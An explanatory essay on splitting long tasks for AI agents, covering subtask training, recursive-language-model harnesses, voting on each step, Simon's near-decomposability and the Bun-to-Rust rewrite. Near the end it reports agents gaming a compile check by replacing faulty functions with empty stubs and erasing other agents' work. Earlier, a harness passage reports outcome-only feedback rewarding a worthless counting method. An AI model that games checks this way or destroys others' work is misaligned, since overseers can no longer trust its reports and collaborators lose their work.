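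These gains are much smaller than the sevenfold improvement that Xie and colleagues got from 500 examples of finding functions. Better searching alone probably can't explain that improvement. The examples must also have taught the model something about using tools and editing files, which an agent doesn't learn when someone gives it the locations.

### Fewer whole examples after practice on parts

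In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a more modest version of the proposal, in which practice on parts reduces the number of whole examples a model needs. They first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on separate steps of a code repair: finding the relevant files, editing the code and writing a test. The model completed each step in a single reply instead of working as an agent. They then fine-tuned it on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing complete repairs as an agent.

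The original model, without this practice, did best when trained on all 5,016 records (about 400 million tokens). The practised model matched that result with about 100 records and 8 million tokens, or 48 times less data. When trained on all the records, the practised model fixed 48.6% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. It also kept making progress beyond 70 rounds of action, while the original model's gains faded after about 50.

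If the same saving applied to long software projects, a developer might need 100 recordings instead of 5,000. At Kim's rates, recordings of projects like the booking site would then cost $8 million instead of $400 million.

But before the model trained on separate steps, it trained on 150 billion tokens of software data. More than half of this data was synthetic examples of reasoning and of agents at work, each repeated four times. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that had only this first stage, without the later fine-tuning and RL on separate steps. It adapted more slowly with very few records, but with 200 it was about as good as the others. Much of the saving may therefore have come from the general software data rather than from training on particular skills.

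### Training on four steps, testing on sixteen

A developer who trains an agent on small tasks also needs its skills to carry over to longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that turns one table into another through a series of operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step, the agent sees all the tables made so far and chooses between two suggested operations.

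A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 jobs of four operations each completed all 20 test jobs of that length, but only 5 of 20 with eight operations and none of 20 with sixteen. Another copy of the model, trained on 50 jobs of sixteen operations each, completed 17 of the 20 sixteen-operation test jobs. Both training sets contained 800 operations in total.

The longer jobs used familiar operations but left many more old tables in the agent's view. From the fifth step of a sixteen-step job onwards, the copy trained on short jobs chose the right operation 50.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. This happened even when Nie and colleagues ensured that every earlier step was correct, so accumulated mistakes weren't the cause. When they hid the contents of every table except the one needed next, the same copy completed all 20 of the eight-step jobs and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step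 ones.

The model had learned the operations but not how to ignore what had become irrelevant. By week five of the booking site project, most of what the programmer has read no longer matters to the function they are writing. A program could hide the irrelevant material, but it would have to know what the next step needs, as Nie and colleagues' program did. Larger models may be better at ignoring such material. A 27-billion-parameter model with no special training completed 16 of the 20 longest jobs with nothing hidden.

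Developers can also keep some of the wider project in each piece. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and Miao (2026) train an agent for very long tasks, such as reproducing the results of a research paper. They cut long records into overlapping pieces that all keep the beginning of the record, so each piece includes the original request. They then train the agent with RL in stages, with a longer time limit at each stage. This method lets a model train on records that are too long for it to take in at once, but it doesn't reduce the need for complete records, and a leading model had to supply thousands of them.

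### A thousand tasks in a day

Examples are scarcer in robotics than in software, because a person usually has to guide the robot through each one. Earlier systems that learned many tasks needed about 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot arm 1,000 household tasks from one demonstration each. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours, about a minute each. At that pace, 200 demonstrations of every task would take 3,400 hours.

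The method splits each movement into two phases. In the alignment phase, the arm moves to a good starting position, such as holding a plug in front of a socket, and it can take any of many routes to get there. In the interaction phase, it pushes the plug in, and the exact movement matters. The demonstrator records only the interaction phase.

When someone asks for a task, the robot searches its stored demonstrations for the same kind of action and picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object in front of it. It estimates how the object has moved or turned since the demonstration and applies the same change to the arm's starting position. For example, if a mug is now 20 centimetres further left, the arm starts 20 centimetres further left. The robot then repeats the recorded movement from there.

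Very little of this requires learning a new task, because the alignment comes from geometry and the interaction from the demonstration. Similarly, a coding agent doesn't have to learn to find every place that calls a function if an ordinary program lists them.

To separate the effects of splitting and retrieval, Dreczkowski and colleagues also built versions that used a trained neural network instead of retrieval for one or both phases, and compared them with a single network that learned the entire movement. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, splitting made learning about ten times as efficient. Two networks, one for each phase, did better than a single network of the same design, so splitting helped even without retrieval. The version that used retrieval for both phases did better with three demonstrations per task than any other version did with 50.

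The split versions' advantage shrank as the data grew. They improved quickly up to about ten demonstrations per task and had levelled off by 50, while the single network improved fastest between 10 and 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the single network to overtake the split versions eventually, as undivided networks did in machine translation, but this never happened in their experiments.

Variety also helped the single network. When Dreczkowski and colleagues spread 150 demonstrations over 50 tasks instead of 10, it got better at the tasks it had trained on, even with only three demonstrations of each, while the pair of separate networks got worse. This is likely because a network trained on complete movements can learn patterns that many tasks share, and splitting the movements hides some of them. A developer who trains a coding agent only on separate exercises might lose something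 similar without noticing, because the exercises would still work well at first.

In the large experiment, the robot succeeded in 78.25% of its attempts at the 1,000 tasks and 68% of its attempts at 100 further tasks with unfamiliar objects. Dreczkowski and colleagues didn't test the single network on the same 1,000 tasks, so the comparison between methods comes only from the smaller experiments.

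Many of the failures happened because the robot couldn't correct itself once the interaction started. If it misjudged the position of a socket by a few millimetres, it missed. It sometimes overlooked a kettle's spout, which is small compared with the body, and approached the kettle from the wrong side. Cloth and soft bags were difficult because they react differently each time. The robot also couldn't combine two demonstrations, so if a new object needed a movement halfway between them, it picked one and could fail.

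The split was easy to choose because each task involved a single contact between the arm, or something it was holding, and one object. Longer jobs need several such tasks in the right order. Some evidence suggests that robots built around separate skills do relatively well at these jobs. In *AtomicVLA*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave different skills their own specialised parts of a network. They report that their model outperformed a leading robot model by 2.4% on a general set of simulated tasks and by 10% on a set of long ones. On long tasks with a real robot, it outperformed comparison models by 18.3%.

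Choosing the order of the skills is a separate problem. Dreczkowski and colleagues gave a language model the list of skills their robot had learned and asked it to plan longer jobs, which the robot didn't carry out. For toast on a plate, the model sensibly planned to put the bread in the toaster, take it out and place it on the plate. If each step succeeded 78.25% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete all three about 48% of the time. For a cocktail, the model listed eight steps, which at the same rate would all succeed only about 14% of the time. The cocktail plan would have failed regardless, because it had the robot pour from a measuring cup without first picking it up.

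## Combining parts with a program and catching errors

Nie and colleagues' agent usually succeeded at jobs four times as long as those it had trained on if a program hid the tables the agent no longer needed. A harness can therefore do some of the combining that a model would otherwise have to learn. It splits the task, gives the model a small input of a familiar kind in each call, and joins the results with ordinary code. For the salon's website, one call might include the code that stores appointments and a request to let customers cancel, but not the five weeks of messages that came before that request. If harnesses can do this for most long work, it matters much less that models trained on single exercises are bad at combining them.

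### The mismanaged geniuses hypothesis

*The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) argues that people get far less out of the leading language models than they could. It observes that models do better than the brightest people in the hardest mathematics and programming contests, but are unreliable at long jobs that seem easy. The essay proposes that this is mostly because of how people organise the separate calls to a model, and that the next big gain in ability will come from models that manage themselves.

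Most harnesses split one kind of task the way one engineer chose, so they often need rewriting when the task or the model changes. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code are more flexible, because the model can write a rough plan without knowing the solution and give the pieces to other copies of itself. Zhang and colleagues want to give models more ways to split a task, then train them to choose good ones. An agent that has to write a separate request for each helper may manage a dozen helpers, while one that can write a loop in code can start thousands.

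The hypothesis works only if the model can learn to split tasks well. The essay offers one result in favour of this premise, though it comes from searching text, which is about the easiest kind of work to split. A 4-billion-parameter model in a suitable harness solved almost none of a set of problems that required finding eight items in a million tokens of text. After RL on finding one item in 32,000 tokens, it solved all of them.

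A harder test is LongCoT, a benchmark by some of the researchers who built the chains of school maths problems. Its problems consist of steps that models can do separately but often fail to do together. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab used an easier version with 500 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model the benchmark's creators had tested, solved 38.7% of these by itself. It solved 50.6% inside a recursive language model (RLM), a harness that lets the model write programs that call other models. The table gives the percentages by subject.

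| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 in an RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 |

The gains in chess and logic are weak evidence about splitting tasks, because a model that can run code can solve many such problems with a standard search program. In mathematics and computer science, the model often tried every possibility until it ran out of time. It sometimes split a problem sensibly and gave the pieces to helpers, but it rarely checked their answers.

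Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code read the attempts overnight and write tips. It described how LongCoT problems fit together, worked through an invented example, and warned against brute force. With the tips, GPT-5.2 solved 65.6% of the problems in the RLM. Without the RLM, similar tips generally made GPT-5.2 do worse, so the advice wasn't enough by itself.

This is good evidence that the model had abilities it wasn't using, but weaker evidence that models can manage their own work, because the tips explained how to split the problems. Claude Code had also read attempts at the same 500 problems, so the tips may work better on those problems than on new ones.

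### How a recursive language model works

In an ordinary coding agent, everything the model has read and done stays in its input, which grows as the work goes on. An RLM instead stores the long text in a programming environment. The main model receives only the parts that its code prints, up to about 20,000 characters at a time. Its code can also call a language model as a function, and each call receives only the text that the code passes to it.

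Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, give an example with 787 trivia questions. The task is to decide whether questions about places are more or less common than questions about people. Nothing in the text labels the questions, so a program can't simply count them. The main model works as follows:

1. It prints the first 500 characters to see the format.
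2. It writes code that extracts the questions.
3. It groups them into batches of 20 and tries one batch on a sub-call.
4. It sends 40 batches to separate sub-calls, which label each question.
5. It counts 108 places and 143 people, and answers that places are less common.

In a test with 6,374 questions, the model wrote essentially the same program, which made 321 sub-calls instead of 41. The sub-calls still labelled up to 20 questions each, and the main model took seven turns, one fewer than before.

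Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution". A model's distribution is roughly the range of inputs its training has prepared it for. A file of 6,374 questions may be far outside that range, but a batch of 20 is well inside it. The exact batch need not have appeared in training, as long as the model handles that kind of input reliably.

They also derive a lower limit on how well an RLM does on a new task. If a perfect score is 1, then

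new score ≥ 1 − a − b − c

where a is how far the system fell short of a perfect score in training, b is how much the main model's choice of program changes on the new task, and c is how much worse those programs work there. If a is 0.05, b is 0.10 and c is 0.05, the score is at least 0.80. The formula is close to bookkeeping, since it doesn't predict that b and c will be small. But it does separate two ways to fail, because a model can choose a different program or run the same program with worse results.

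The sub-calls don't have to be very accurate in the trivia example. In the long tests they labelled about 84% of questions correctly, so roughly 1,000 of 6,374 labels would be wrong. The comparison can still be right if the mistakes are spread over both groups. But in a chain of 20 steps that each depend on the last, 84% accuracy per step would give the right answer only about 3% of the time. RLMs therefore have their clearest advantage on wide tasks, which contain many small pieces that don't depend on each other.

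### Practising on short tasks and testing on long ones

Zhang and colleagues used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. They compared the RLM with the model alone and with two other harnesses. Pi, a typical coding-agent harness, can start helpers but not from inside a program. The code-only harness is an RLM without sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100 on the long versions before and after training.

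| Task | Times longer | Model alone | Pi | Code only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items in a long text | 64 | 0 → 1 | 13 → 33 | 0 → 56 | 2 → 88 |
| Following links in a network | 2–8 | 8 → 8 | 17 → 12 | 14 → 84 | 30 → 98 |
| Various questions about documents | 8 | 30 → 37 | 29 → 20 | 11 → 28 | 26 → 40 |
| Labelling and counting questions | 8 | 32 → 32 | 20 → 20 | 14 → 0 | 32 → 60 |
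| Listing pairs of users | 4 | 24 → 28 | 0 → 1 | 10 → 34 | 18 → 75 |
| Picking the best answer from a list | 16 | 28 → 36 | 6 → 10 | 16 → 32 | 24 → 46 |

Most of these tests have only 20 to 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The first row is also unfair to the model working alone, because texts of two to four million tokens are far longer than it can normally take in. But the RLM improved on every task, and some of its gains are too large to be due to chance.

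The code-only harness did well on tasks that a short program could solve entirely, such as following links. It did badly on tasks that required reading and judging each line, and training reduced its score on counting questions to zero.

Pi's failures show how training on short tasks can go wrong. In one counting task, the model had to identify which of two kinds of question was more common. It assigned a helper to count the lines with each label, although the file contained no labels. The helper returned 12 and 1. The model's answer happened to be right, so it got full marks. On a file eight times as long, it made the same requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong. In the formula, b was almost zero and c was large. Feedback based only on the final result had rewarded a worthless method, which could easily happen because the question had so few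 possible answers.

The RLM could also apply a method it had practiced to a new subject. After practicing ranking tweets by whether they accused a Gulf monarchy of playing both sides, the model ranked conversations by whether a chatbot had insisted that it was a real person. It wrote nearly the same program for both tasks, with one sub-call to score each item and a line of code to sort the scores. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on the practice task and 0.77 on the new one.

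The results were less impressive on eight harder tests that didn't share a structure with the training tasks. The 30-billion-parameter model averaged 22.6% by itself but only 15.3% in the RLM. Training on the short tasks raised the RLM's average to 22.3%, about the same as the model's original score without a harness. A newer and stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 30.5% alone and 46.1% in the RLM, and training on the short tasks added just 2.4 points. A harness can therefore lower a weak model's scores, because the model has to be able to use it.

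### Training on stand-ins

Zhang and colleagues then tried training the main model on artificial tasks that resemble the real ones. For each of the eight tests, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples and some of Qwen's earlier attempts. Opus had to devise a program that would solve such tasks, then build an artificial environment whose tasks the same program would solve. For example, the artificial environment for a test about real companies' accounts contained annual reports from invented companies.

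In three of the environments, even the sub-calls were simulated. When the main model sent out a page to be read, a simple program returned a prepared answer, sometimes with a deliberate mistake. This let the main model practise organising the work without real sub-calls. In one environment, simulating the sub-calls cut the average time per attempt from 229 seconds to 50.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 records of successful work in these environments, most of them from the main model. After fine-tuning, its average score on the real tests rose from 46.1% to 58.5%, and it needed about a third as many turns.

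A developer might train a model to manage a long project, such as the booking site, by having a program play the other workers. The model would ask for a calendar, and seconds later the program would report that the calendar was ready but two tests had failed. The model could then practise two months of planning in an afternoon. This practice would help only if the simulated workers failed in the ways real ones do, and somebody would need experience of real projects to know how real workers fail.

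Scores rose more on tests where the stand-ins shared wording with the real tasks. In three of the tests, the stand-ins shared almost no wording with the real tasks, and scores rose by 0.1, 1.7 and 4.8 points. In the other five, the stand-ins kept some or all of the real instructions but used different documents, and scores rose by 10 to 31 points. Part of the gain may therefore come from recognising familiar instructions, although the tests differ in other ways and one of the three had little room for improvement. Opus also designed each stand-in for a particular test. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can be taught a known split than that models can find splits themselves.

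The trained model still had trouble completing several tasks in a row. Zhang and colleagues picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If success on each task were independent, the model would complete about 90% of chains. It completed 55.2% when it did the whole chain in one continuous attempt, and 47.2% when it was instructed to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after each one. After fine-tuning on artificial chains that included these handovers, it completed 77.5%.

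So the model also had to practise handing over work. The version of Qwen without the stand-in training got the same handover practice, but its success rate fell from 19.3% to 9.9%, probably because it still couldn't do the individual tasks reliably.

### Does each extra hour add the same risk?

Much of the case for harnesses rests on the idea that long tasks fail because small errors add up. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a simple version of this idea in 2025. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

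S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is pⁿ with time in place of steps, and h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance.

If an agent has a half-life of 40 hours, roughly the current horizon, the formula gives it an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 13 hours and a 99% chance on tasks of about 35 minutes. The booking site takes 320 hours, or eight half-lives, so the agent would complete it once in 256 attempts on average. To complete it 99% of the time, an agent would need a half-life of about 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work.

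When researchers fit a failure rate to agents' results, the rate goes down as a task continues, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this account. This may be because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure each hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The average risk of failing in the first hour is 10.5%. After ten hours, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks and 89% of the surviving tasks are easy, so the average risk is only 3% an hour, even though no single task has become safer. Agents might also become less likely to fail as they go, for instance by fixing early mistakes.

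How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes. An hour of typing and an hour of thinking about a design may require very different numbers of actions. And the same model has much longer horizons in some fields than in others, which a single failure rate can't explain.

Long tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to accumulated errors. They tend to have vaguer goals and require more taste. Many of METR's long tasks depend on specialised knowledge of subjects such as cryptography, although current models know a lot about these. Agents also manage time badly, and often misjudge how long something will take or keep trying an approach that isn't working. Each of these causes needs a different remedy. For example, repeating every step three times won't help an agent that lacks the necessary knowledge.

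Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models a correct plan and all the necessary facts, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. The models still became less accurate as the task went on. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes on later steps. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but models that reasoned at length before each answer mostly avoided it.

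In such a task, the failure rate rises after the first mistake, so pⁿ overestimates the chance of success. A harness can reduce the problem by giving each call only the current state of the work, without the history. Leaving out the history can't remove a mistake already in that state, such as a wrong total, so the harness has to catch mistakes before they enter the state.

### A million steps without an error

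The simplest way to catch a mistake is to do each step several times. Suppose an agent has to make 100 two-way choices and gets each one right 99% of the time, which gives it a 37% chance of getting all of them right. Now suppose that three independent calls make each choice and the harness takes the majority's answer. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

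The chance that all 100 choices are right is then 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. The harness needs three times as many calls, but nobody has to improve the model. Single calls would do as well only if the model's error rate fell to about a thirtieth of its current level.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a far longer task. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Leading models had solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

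They used a separate model call for each move. Each call received only a description of the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new positions. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

For every move, the harness collected answers until one of them had three more votes than any other. If the first three answers agreed, it moved on. In general, if a call is right with probability p, there is only one likely wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, then

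P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a step goes wrong about once in a billion times, and the chance of a million correct moves is about 99.9%. With p = 0.99, a lead of three gives a 34% chance, and a lead of four gives 99%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

The harness also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues suspected that badly formatted answers came from confused reasoning, so they threw them out instead of repairing them with a program, as developers often do. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for short answers.

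The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed at least three calls for each move, or more than 3.1 million in total, though most could run in parallel. The first three votes on each move accounted for almost all of the cost, since few moves needed more. GPT-4.1-mini's combination of price and accuracy gave it the lowest expected cost, by thousands of dollars, although other commercial models in the study were more accurate or cheaper per token.

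This was affordable only because each call made a single move. Votes count together only if they match exactly, and two calls that each make 1,000 moves will rarely produce the same list. If the model is right 99% of the time on each move, the formula gives an expected cost about 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000. Small subtasks therefore make errors easier to correct and training data easier to collect.

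The result is strong evidence against the claim that errors must accumulate in long tasks. We learn less from it about how to train models, because nobody trained GPT-4.1-mini for the puzzle. The puzzle is also unusually convenient in that a few lines of ordinary code can solve it, each step has one right answer once the strategy is fixed, and a short list of disk positions captures everything that matters from earlier steps. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a program could solve it, but say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, which they supplied in every prompt.

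### When votes don't help

Voting works only if the calls make different mistakes. In the example with 100 choices, suppose half the errors are shared, so that on 0.5% of choices every call gives the same wrong answer. Three votes then raise the chance of success from 37% to only about 60%. Even a thousand votes couldn't raise it above 61%, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Voting can even do harm on steps the model usually gets wrong, and one such step is enough to make a long project fail. If the model gets a step wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong 65% of the time, and the answer chosen by requiring a three-vote lead is wrong 77% of the time.

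Even in the Tower of Hanoi, separate answers to the same move sometimes shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong noticeably more often when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers barely changed the average error rate but removed some of the shared errors, which were the greater danger. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

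Copies of a model probably share many more errors when they write software. If the instructions don't mention time zones, three copies may all write code that stores the salon's appointments without one, and a vote among them won't catch the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions for each call or using different models, which should make the mistakes less alike. A test that tries to book the same slot twice is usually better than another vote because it doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own code, though someone has to think of the test first.

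Votes are also hard to count when there are many right answers. Two good booking forms will almost never contain identical code, so the harness needs a way to decide whether they are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues propose using a language model to judge this. That model can also make mistakes, and if it is the same model that wrote the code, it may make the same mistakes.

The biggest limitation is that the harness votes only on the steps in the plan. If the plan assumes one stylist per appointment, the calls may vote correctly on every function in the calendar and still miss that a wedding may need several. Similarly, an RLM's sub-calls can label every batch correctly while the main program counts the wrong thing. Some work may not split cleanly into parts, and for other work, finding the right split may be most of the job.

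Meyerson and colleagues have begun to use voting to choose the plan as well. A preliminary version of their system uses some model calls to propose ways to divide a task in two and others to vote on the proposals, and repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a task that people have long known how to split and whose answers any computer can check.

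## Work that does not divide cleanly

Most projects don't divide as neatly as the Tower of Hanoi, because their pieces depend on one another in many more ways. A developer who wants to split such a project, for a harness or for training exercises, has to find the places where the dependence is weak.

### Strong links and weak links

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) explained when people can understand or build a complicated system piece by piece. He observed that complex systems often consist of clusters within clusters, such as cells in organs or families in villages. He suggested finding the clusters in a society by charting who talks to whom and looking for groups whose members talk to each other a lot.

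A system is nearly decomposable if the links inside each cluster are much stronger than the links between clusters. Simon's example is a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat from one cubicle spreads through its room within hours but takes days to even out across the building. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature for this afternoon can ignore the other rooms. For next week, they need the other rooms' average temperatures, but not the temperature of every cubicle.

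Simon also gave a reason to build things in clusters. In his example, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. If the phone rings during 1% of the steps, Tempus finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, while Hora finishes about nine in ten of the groups he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch (an exact calculation gives about 2,000).

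Hora's advantage depends entirely on finished groups staying finished. Suppose a software project has ten parts, and a change to one part has a 5% chance of forcing a change in each of the others. Each change then causes 0.45 further changes on average, and those cause more, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, including the first. If the probability is 10%, the total is ten. Above about 11%, each change causes more than one other on average, and the work may never end. Splitting the project into more parts can also raise the total. With 20 parts and a probability of 5%, the total is 20.

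Even a weak link between parts can have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about Simon's ideas, points out that non-linear causes, which the 1962 paper leaves out, are a problem for near-decomposability. A small gap in a wall lets through only a little heat, but one wrong unit in a line of code can ruin every booking on the salon's website.

### Four problems with splitting the booking site

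The salon's owner wants a waiting list for days that are fully booked. To turn this into a subtask, someone has to decide who gets the slot when a customer cancels, and nobody knows yet. The first version uses the obvious rule and offers the slot to whoever has waited longest. After a week, the receptionist complains that a stranger got Saturday morning ahead of a customer of fifteen years, and a stylist wants to keep the shortest gaps for fringe trims. People at the salon could work out the rule they wanted only after trying one that turned out to be wrong. Making "find out what the salon wants" a separate subtask doesn't help much, because nobody can check the answer until some version of the waiting list exists.

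A choice in one part can also restrict another without anyone noticing. The programmer who builds the calendar stores each appointment as one unbroken block of a stylist's time, which is sensible by the standards of that subtask and passes every test. But hair dye takes perhaps 40 minutes to develop, and the stylists use that time to cut someone else's hair. A month later, a second programmer starts on the staff timetable and finds that the calendar can't record a stylist as free partway through an appointment.

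Some knowledge takes too long to hand over. The blogger ezyang (2026) considers what a language model would need in order to act like a senior engineer. It may be enough for someone to write down enough of the surrounding context, but they would have to do this again for every project. Or a single set of instructions might teach the model to collect context itself, in which case it may have to talk to people. A programmer who spends an afternoon at the salon's reception desk learns hundreds of things. Each would take only a sentence to write down, but the programmer can't tell which ones the next subtask will require.

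A worker without full knowledge of a project has to guess at the rest. According to *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, the trade-off between guessing and asking has no perfect solution, because a coding agent that stopped to confirm every assumption would get nothing done. Splitting a task makes the problem worse, since each worker sees less of the project and has to assume more.

Finally, every part can pass its tests while the whole is wrong. Suppose the calendar reserves a slot for 10 minutes while the customer pays, and the payment page allows 15 minutes to enter card details. Both parts meet their specifications, but a customer who pays after 12 minutes may have paid for a slot that the calendar has already given to someone else. Only a test that runs both parts together and takes more than 10 minutes to pay would expose this.

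Making the piece larger often solves this without requiring a whole project. An exercise can teach a model about a strong link only if it includes both ends. "Build the payment page" can't teach a model to coordinate two time limits, but "build a calendar that takes payments" can, and it might take a person a day rather than two months. The wrong rule for the waiting list is harder to turn into an exercise because no one can discover the problem until people use the website.

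### People who see only a piece

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment on factored cognition, Ought's idea of combining many small contributions. Each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then left it to the next, who had to continue from the notes and code so far. The organisers wanted to learn how hard it is to solve problems this way.

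Some of the work suited the relay well. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a programmer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The test's goal fits in one sentence, and the rest of the program only needs its yes-or-no answer. In Simon's terms, the test's parts are strongly linked to each other, with one weak link to everything else. A half-formed idea about how to solve the puzzle is much harder to pass on. One participant said the experience had changed how they document their own projects, so that they can resume work on them faster.

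Handovers also take up working time. Suppose programmers take ten-minute turns, and each leaves notes that take every later programmer a minute to read. The first programmer works for ten minutes, the second for nine, and the tenth for one. The eleventh spends the whole turn reading, so the relay can do only 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 minutes of work, however many people join. Programmers can avoid this limit by rewriting the notes to keep them short, but then someone has to judge what to leave out.

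In another experiment, Ought had people evaluate arguments one step at a time. Each argument supported a claim about a text with direct quotes. Ought found that this method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, because a false claim tended to need an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought concluded that the method was brittle in its existing form, even for arguments of one to five steps. It expected better results from larger trees of subquestions, more kinds of evidence and different guidelines.

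These experiments are weak evidence against splitting up work. They involved few people and very short turns, and Ought tended to choose tests that would support its plan for safe AI if they succeeded but would not refute it if they failed. But the disagreements are a reason to worry about process supervision, which depends on such judgements.

### Could a newcomer take over?

The relay suggests that we can judge how easily any task splits by imagining that the programmer leaves halfway through and a capable stranger takes over, with the notes, the code and a short conversation. If the stranger can soon continue at full speed, the task is easy to split, because any point in it can serve as a boundary. If the stranger needs weeks to catch up, the task is hard to split, because only the first programmer knows much of what the project requires.

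A task's length can also be measured by the shortest turn that would let a series of newcomers finish it, each taking over from the last, rather than by how long one person would take. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that most tasks would split into eight-hour turns. If so, an agent that could reliably work for eight hours might complete projects of almost any length, with another program assigning the work.

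The number of turns a project needs depends on how long each newcomer spends catching up. The booking site takes 320 hours of work, or 40 eight-hour turns if nobody has to catch up. If each newcomer needs two hours to catch up, it takes about 53 turns. If they need six, it takes 160, and if they need eight, it never gets finished. Catching up on the price list might take ten minutes, but catching up on the calendar in week six could take most of a day.

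AI agents may be better than people at taking over someone else's work, because they can read thousands of lines of code in minutes and quickly absorb a complicated situation if someone has written it down. So the measure may be too pessimistic for agents when good records exist. But reading quickly doesn't help with information that nobody recorded. The programmer who built the calendar, for example, would have thought "appointments are unbroken blocks" was too obvious to put in the notes.

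### Rewriting a program that already works

In 2026, AI agents completed some very large software projects by splitting them into pieces. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best documented. Bun, a tool for running and testing JavaScript code, contained 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Sumner wanted it in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and estimated that the work would take a small team a year. Copies of Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days while he supervised.

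Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating patterns from one language to the other. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files, about 23 each, while other copies looked for mistakes. None of the new code worked at first. Claude fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

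Having the old program to work from removed most of the difficulties that splitting a project usually causes. Every subtask had the clear goal of reproducing what the old file did. The original developers had already decided how the parts fit together, and whatever they knew about how Bun should behave was in the code or in a test suite with a million assertions. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on both versions. A salon that wanted its ten-year-old booking site rewritten in another programming language would be in a similar position.

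Problems arose mostly where the parts weren't independent. The agents shared a copy of the project, and some ran commands that hid or erased the others' work. Sumner wanted about 100 separately compiled units, but parts of the old code depended on each other, so he first had agents decide where each piece belonged. When he asked them to get every unit to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but made the program useless. This continued until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

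Reviewers caught some mistakes that crossed a boundary between parts. In one case, an agent wrote code that passed memory to an outside library and then immediately released it, before the library had used it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a second copy of Claude, which had seen only the changes and was told to assume they were wrong, found the fault.

The Rust port of Bun worked well enough to use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the installed version of Claude Code, which suggests that the port was already running on millions of devices.

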